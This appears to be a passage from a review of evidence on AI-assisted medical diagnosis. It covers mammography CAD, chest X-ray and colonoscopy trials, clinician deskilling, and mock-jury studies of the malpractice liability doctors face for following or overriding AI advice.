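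CAD may also have led radiologists to miss cancers. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD removes differences in ability, but the radiologists often used CAD at one site and not at another, and the sites may have had different patients. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup result, but it fits an earlier reader study they cite, in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it.

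*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women, tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. That comparison is useful to programmes that want to replace a second reader, but it cannot show whether CAD improves a single reader's performance.

### What carries over to current models

The most important difference between CAD and current models is how often a prompt is worth acting on. In PRAIM, fewer than 4,000 safety-net alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, so every alert was worth checking carefully. CAD's marks mostly gave the radiologist more to check, but current models can also score the whole examination, which lets a programme give low-scoring examinations fewer readings, as MASAI did.

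CAD's failure is therefore a poor reason to expect current models to fail, especially since AI-supported screening in the randomised MASAI trial found more cancers with almost no additional false alarms. But missing marks are still a danger, since the experienced NHS readers in Taib's experiment found far fewer of the cancers that a modern system had left unmarked.

The history of CAD also shows the risk of relying on reader studies. Most US clinics had adopted the software before anyone had studied its effects on a large number of patients. Lehman and colleagues put its cost at more than $400 million a year.

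### Chest X-rays in live care

The best evidence that AI can help radiologists read chest X-rays in practice comes from a randomised trial in South Korea. Nam, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population*, assigned 10,476 people having health checks to have their X-ray read with or without AI. The same three radiologists, with 13 to 36 years' experience, read the X-rays in both groups. The main outcome was the detection of "actionable" lung nodules, meaning those large enough to need follow-up and confirmed by CT within three months.

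| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,238 | 5,238 |
| X-rays reported as positive | 122 | 100 |
| False referrals | 56 | 56 |
| Actionable nodules found | 31 (0.59%) | 13 (0.25%) |
| Malignant nodules found | 8 | 0 |

With AI, the radiologists found 3.4 more actionable nodules per 1,000 people (odds ratio 2.4, 95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.7) without making more false referrals. RSNA's *AI Improves Lung Nodule Detection on Chest X-rays* (2023) shows one example, a faint spot on a 60-year-old woman's X-ray. The software gave it an 81% probability of being abnormal, the radiologist reported it, and a biopsy confirmed cancer.

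Disease was as rare in this trial as it normally is, which is an advantage over reader studies. AuntMinnie's *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting* quotes an accompanying editorial by the radiologist William Auffermann, which put the share of X-rays with actionable nodules at 1.1%, compared with nearly 50% abnormal cases in some earlier studies. At that rate, about 115 participants had such a nodule. If they were split evenly between the groups, the radiologists found about 54% with AI and 23% without it, so they missed almost half even with AI.

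The single-centre trial counted nodules found, so it cannot show whether the participants lived longer. The detection of the eight cancers is encouraging, but the AI group could by chance have included more people with visible cancers.

In the randomised English trial by Woznitza and colleagues, readers could see the AI's marks in both groups. The results for the 558 patients later diagnosed with lung cancer are therefore only observational evidence of how often readers and the AI disagreed.

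| Written report | AI result | Patients with cancer | Median days from X-ray to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

In 53 patients, the reader reported a normal X-ray although the AI had flagged something. Some of these overrides were probably mistakes that delayed a diagnosis by weeks. In others, the AI may have flagged something unrelated to the cancer, such as an enlarged heart. Always deferring to the AI would have raised thousands of additional false alarms, because expert reviewers judged its "opacity" finding to be wrong on 11,284 X-rays.

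A faster or better reading also helps only if the rest of the care pathway can respond. Moving suspicious X-rays up the queue sped up reports in the English trial, but the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. In earlier research by some of the same team, which used no AI, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days.

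Newer studies test models that write reports. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a prospective study of 296 patients in which AI assistance improved ratings of report quality and cut reading time by 18.3%. These results don't show whether doctors missed less disease.

Researchers have published plans for two further randomised trials. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a Brazilian trial that introduces AI to different groups at different times, in random order. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* describes a trial in Taiwan that randomly assigns hospital wards to work with or without AI that detects misplaced tubes and collapsed lungs. The Taiwanese trial will measure deaths,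 complications and length of stay, which matter more to patients than the number of findings.

### Colonoscopies without AI after AI arrives

These studies measure clinicians' performance while they have AI. A Polish study examined how experienced doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

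Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the endoscopist's screen. The software was on some days and off on others as part of a separate randomised trial. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. The study is observational because the centres were not randomly assigned to introduce AI.

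| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, although these were too rare for a precise comparison.

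All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. A comment published with the study, quoted by Scimex, calls it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. This claim is too strong for a before-and-after study with no comparison group of centres without AI.

### Other explanations for the fall

The patients examined in the later period may have differed from those examined earlier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres could examine more people from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy. The number of these diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age,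 but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. People who had waited longer may have had less urgent symptoms and fewer adenomas.

The endoscopists' workload may also have changed. Endoscopists who have to hurry find less, and the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Diagnostic examinations increased, but they at least partly replaced screening examinations, so the rise does not show that the endoscopists were busier overall.

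Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same software raised the detection rate by a relative 20% or so. If the patients and the endoscopists' skill had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have risen from 28.4% to about 34%, but it was 25.3%. Detection was therefore about 9 points lower than expected with AI and 6 points lower without it, which is hard to explain if the endoscopists had become careless only on days when the AI was off. Something that affected every examination, such as patients having fewer adenomas or a general decline in attention, fits better.

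The fall was 15.1 points among the five female endoscopists and 2.9 points among the 14 men, and the men's fall could be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, so the overall result may reflect something specific to a few endoscopists or their centres. Rates also fell most at the centres where they were initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

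If AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. The analysis includes an average of only 39 AI-assisted examinations per endoscopist, which seems too few to erase decades of practice. But an endoscopist could quickly get used to waiting for a mark to appear. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. Attention might recover within days, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

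Later evidence is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, presents it as a reassuring sign that endoscopists who use AI learn from it over the long term. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work for periods with and without AI, in random order.

If using AI on some days makes clinicians worse on the others, randomised trials of AI would overstate its benefit, because the group without AI would no longer represent ordinary care. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for colonoscopy trials. It could also apply to Nam's trial, because the same three radiologists read both groups' X-rays. But the effect would have to be very large to explain why they found more than twice as many nodules with AI.

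### Trainees

Radiologists who learn with AI may never develop some skills. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) calls this "never-skilling".

Trainees who see the AI's answer from the start get fewer chances to struggle with a difficult case, make a mistake and find out why. Wu suggests having trainees interpret each image before they see the AI's answer. This is a concern rather than a measured loss, and Wu lists AI's effects on trainees' accuracy, speed of learning and independence as questions for research.

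Existing studies of trainees mostly measure how they perform while using AI aids. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, 13 residents and seven breast radiologists read 100 sets of mammograms with and without CAD. The residents' sensitivity rose from 75.4% to 78.0% and the specialists' from 81.1% to 84.3%. These figures don't measure how well the residents would read alone after several years of training with CAD. To find out, researchers could randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI and then test both groups without it.

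An aid may also teach, as AI Consult seems to have done in the Kenyan clinics, where red alerts became less common over time.

### Keeping enough skill to override

To override wrong advice, a clinician has to notice that it is wrong, which usually requires being able to reach the right answer unaided. A loss of this ability can be hard to detect because performance with AI may improve at the same time. In a hypothetical example, the AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, and the radiologist's unaided accuracy is the same on the cases the AI gets right as on those it gets wrong.

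| | At first | Years later |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's accuracy alone | 75% | 65% |
| Right advice adopted after disagreement | 40% | 80% |
| Wrong advice adopted after disagreement | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy with AI | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Accuracy with AI when the AI is wrong | 60% | 26% |

A hospital that tracked only accuracy with AI would see an improvement of almost four percentage points. It would miss that the radiologist now gets the right answer in only a quarter of the cases where the AI is wrong, and that accuracy would drop to 65% if the software failed. Goldsmith-Pinkham's finding that radiologists rejected fewer of an AI's flagged lung clots by the second year is ambiguous in the same way.

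Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Wu argues that radiologists need not keep doing repetitive tasks that AI can do reliably, as long as they understand each task well enough to recognise when the AI is wrong. On this view, a radiologist could safely stop measuring tumours by hand but would still need to notice a measurement that was obviously too large. The most useful skills to preserve are those needed to catch the errors the AI makes, and a hospital can identify those errors only if it keeps a record of them.

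Hospitals could monitor unaided skill by switching the AI off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did. But if the AI helps find disease, patients seen on those days would receive worse care. Testing clinicians on stored cases avoids this harm, although they may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

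## Mock-jury experiments on following or rejecting AI advice

A clinician who can tell that AI advice is wrong may still hesitate to override it, because a patient's lawyer could use the override as evidence if the case turns out badly. Fear of blame can therefore change how a radiologist responds to an alert they think is probably false, even though the possibility of a jury hearing about the alert does not affect the chance that the patient has the disease.

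Radiologists have reason to think about lawsuits. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years. Diagnostic errors featured in 71.3% of radiology claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, and payments in recent radiology cases averaged about $344,000. In a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% of breast imaging specialists said fear of a lawsuit caused them stress. Some hospitals permanently keep AI findings on the images, which would preserve any alert a radiologist dismissed.

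Courts have decided few cases involving medical AI, so researchers ask members of the public to judge fictional ones.

### A missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer

Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray experiment with saved and deleted AI results, published the main radiology study with colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 lay people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one scenario, the radiologist missed bleeding on a brain scan and the patient suffered permanent brain damage; in the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

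The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or flagged it, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
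| AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

When the AI had flagged the lung cancer that the radiologist missed, 78.7% of mock jurors sided with the patient, again more than when the AI had also missed it. An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little protection. In *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, Xi and Shroff (2025) report no significant difference in either scenario between the version where the AI also erred and the version without AI.

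It may be fair to blame a radiologist more for a miss that the AI caught, since negligence depends on whether the radiologist took reasonable care, and dismissing a warning is relevant to that. But jurors in a lawsuit over a missed disease see only an alert that turned out to be right. In the screening example given earlier, an AI flagged about 103 of 1,000 women, and three or four of those flagged had cancer. A radiologist who dismissed one of those alerts at random would have been right about 97% of the time, but jurors can't know that unless somebody tells them.

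Hindsight also makes jurors less forgiving of a missed abnormality. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI mark on the image may make the miss look even less excusable.

Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic, and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) also reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. But sympathy for contradicting the AI cannot explain the fall from 50% to about 33% in the table, because there the radiologist and the AI agreed. Perhaps jurors reasoned that if a system that seldom misses a bleed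 had missed this one, it must have been hard to see.

### Reading the scan twice

Bettelheim's Axios article of November 23, 2026, reports the 2025 figures and a follow-up published in *Nature Health* in 2026. In the follow-up, Bernstein and colleagues presented 282 participants with a similar lawsuit over a brain scan. According to the managed-care journal AJMC (2026), 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it twice. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

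Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) notes that the team had used the same hypothetical case before. The 75% is close to the earlier 72.9% for a radiologist who contradicted the AI, and the 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI. A second reading may therefore remove most of the extra blame, although the participants came from different experiments.

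Jurors have some reason to count a second reading in the radiologist's favour, because it shows care. But it did not help the patient in the story, because the radiologist still missed the bleed. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's study rarely changed a first answer after seeing that the AI disagreed. A routine second look might therefore reduce radiologists' liability more than it helps patients, and it would take time that many radiologists don't have.

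### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because the law favours standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this expectation with about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either a standard dose of chemotherapy (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed her in every version.

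Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less blame. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

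| Who rated the decision | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Nonstandard dose, as AI advised | Nonstandard dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 experiment, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended it. Rejecting standard advice forfeited both gains and lowered the rating by 1.90 points. Rejecting nonstandard advice and giving the standard dose still lowered it by 0.54 points, because the AI's support had the larger effect, so overriding the AI did not reduce the doctor's blame.

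Tobia and colleagues point out that the advice was wrong for the patient when doctors accepted it and correct when they rejected it. Jurors were therefore more forgiving of following wrong advice than of rejecting correct advice. However, they did not strongly condemn any of the four decisions, since even the least favourable average was close to the middle of the scale.

About a third of the participants failed the comprehension checks, and more of them dropped out of the versions where the doctor rejected the advice. This uneven dropout could have made the remaining groups differ, but the results were similar when the researchers included everyone.

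Tacconelli and colleagues present their US results as a successful replication. The pattern did recur, but the AI's support added only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier effect. The question's wording also differed, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the US sample, so attitudes may have changed less than the smaller effect suggests.

The German physicians' judgments matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These physicians were more lenient overall, and they rated following nonstandard advice as highly as following standard advice. However, all 248 came from academic hospitals and may have had less forensic experience than the experts courts choose. Among German lay people, the AI's support made almost no difference when the doctor gave the nonstandard dose.

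### How blame could change the decision to override

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree, and the doctor thinks the AI is right with probability *p*. Let *f* be the chance that a jury blames the doctor for following wrong advice, and *r* the chance that it blames the doctor for rejecting right advice. If both mistakes are equally likely to reach a jury, following the advice brings a (1 − *p*)*f* chance of blame and overriding it brings a *pr* chance. Following is safer for the doctor whenever

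*p* > *f* / (*f* + *r*)

If *f* and *r* are equal, the threshold is 50%, so a doctor who cares only about blame follows the AI when it is more likely to be right than wrong. In the brain-bleed case, *f* is 0.50 and *r* is 0.729, which lowers the threshold to 41%. The same doctor would then follow the AI even if they thought it had only a 45% chance of being right.

This affects only close decisions. If the same doctor is 80% sure that the AI is wrong, following it brings a 40% chance of blame (0.8 × 0.50) and overriding it brings a 15% chance (0.2 × 0.729). Overriding is better for both the doctor and the patient. Tobia and colleagues likewise note that liability depends on both the chance of harm and how jurors react to it.

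The two possible mistakes are less alike in radiology, where dismissing a true alert can be fatal but following a false one usually leads to an unnecessary scan. If a jury would blame a radiologist for an unnecessary scan only 5% of the time (an invented figure), a radiologist who wanted only to avoid blame would follow up a flagged bleed at any probability above 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.729), or about 6%. The weight that radiologists in Agarwal's experiment gave to missed findings relative to false alarms justified follow-up only above 33%.

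Most of this caution would exist even if radiologists had no AI. On the same assumptions, the threshold is about 8% without AI and 9% when the AI has reported the scan as normal. Fear of blame would therefore also make radiologists override an AI's reassurance too often. It gives them a reason to order more tests, which is not quite the same as a reason to defer to the AI. Bernstein told Axios he is concerned about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

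The calculation could understate the AI's effect because it assumes that patients are equally likely to sue after any miss. With a saved alert as evidence, a lawyer might take a case that would otherwise have seemed too weak. Mock-jury experiments can't measure this because their scenarios start after the patient has sued.

The formula also shows a possible drawback of protecting doctors from liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association has called for laws to protect doctors when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. If such a law halved *f* but left *r* unchanged, the threshold in the brain-bleed example would fall from 41% to 26%. To avoid encouraging doctors to defer to the AI, a law would also have to protect those who had good reasons for overriding it.

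### What happens in real courts

Mock jurors read a short description of a case and answer alone, whereas real jurors deliberate together after hearing experts from both sides, who would probably argue about whether the doctor should have trusted the AI. Most malpractice suits settle before a jury reaches a verdict, although lawyers' expectations about juries influence the settlements.

There are too few real court decisions to check the experiments against. In *Understanding Liability Risk*, Guha and Mello reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions useful for studying physical injuries from AI and other software, including software outside medicine. In an Alabama wrongful-death case over a heart-screening tool, the developer avoided liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors.

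Richard Anderson, who heads a large US malpractice insurer, reports in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that he has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits. That may change, as the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion*. Lawsuits have also followed earlier imaging technologies. In Berlin's data from Cook County, Illinois, the first suit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, but the first over MRI came after only four.

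### Whether clinicians act on the fear

Some clinicians say in interviews that they worry about liability, but the interviews do not show that this worry changes their decisions. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 professionals raised legal concerns about not following AI advice, while two thought AI could help them document and defend their reasoning. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were also wary of the legal risk of not following an AI's recommendation in psychiatry.

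There is broader evidence that malpractice liability influences doctors' decisions, but it could either increase or decrease their use of AI. An economic model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) predicts that doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate and too much when it is high. In the model, high liability gives the developer a stronger reason to make the AI accurate, which encourages doctors to rely on it.

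A small experiment by Bernstein and colleagues is still the closest test of whether radiologists act on their fear of liability. Unnecessary follow-up rose slightly when AI results were kept on file.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomised physicians in China to four groups and analysed results from 96 of them, 24 in each group. Before starting, three of the groups read different statements about how responsibility was divided between clinicians and the AI's developers. All the physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise their answers.

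| Responsibility statement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI side equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Responsibility cues when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not change their accuracy. Physicians in the equal-responsibility group agreed with the AI and revised their answers more often than those in the full-responsibility or control groups, and their accuracy may have fallen (*p* = 0.07). These results do not support the idea that more personal responsibility always makes doctors defer more. They also do not directly test the jury incentive, because the statements did not attach a greater penalty to rejecting correct advice than to following incorrect advice.

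The group that received cues during disagreements also agreed with the AI more often, but its accuracy was 12.5 points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The cues may have helped because they prompted physicians to check their answers when a mistake was most likely. With real patients, physicians might start to ignore such cues after seeing hundreds of them.

A stronger test of the legal incentive would track how often clinicians override AI advice before and after a US state changes its liability rules, and compare the change with the change in states whose rules stayed the same. Researchers would also need to know which overrides were correct, because a fall in overrides could mean either more defensive medicine or better use of the AI.
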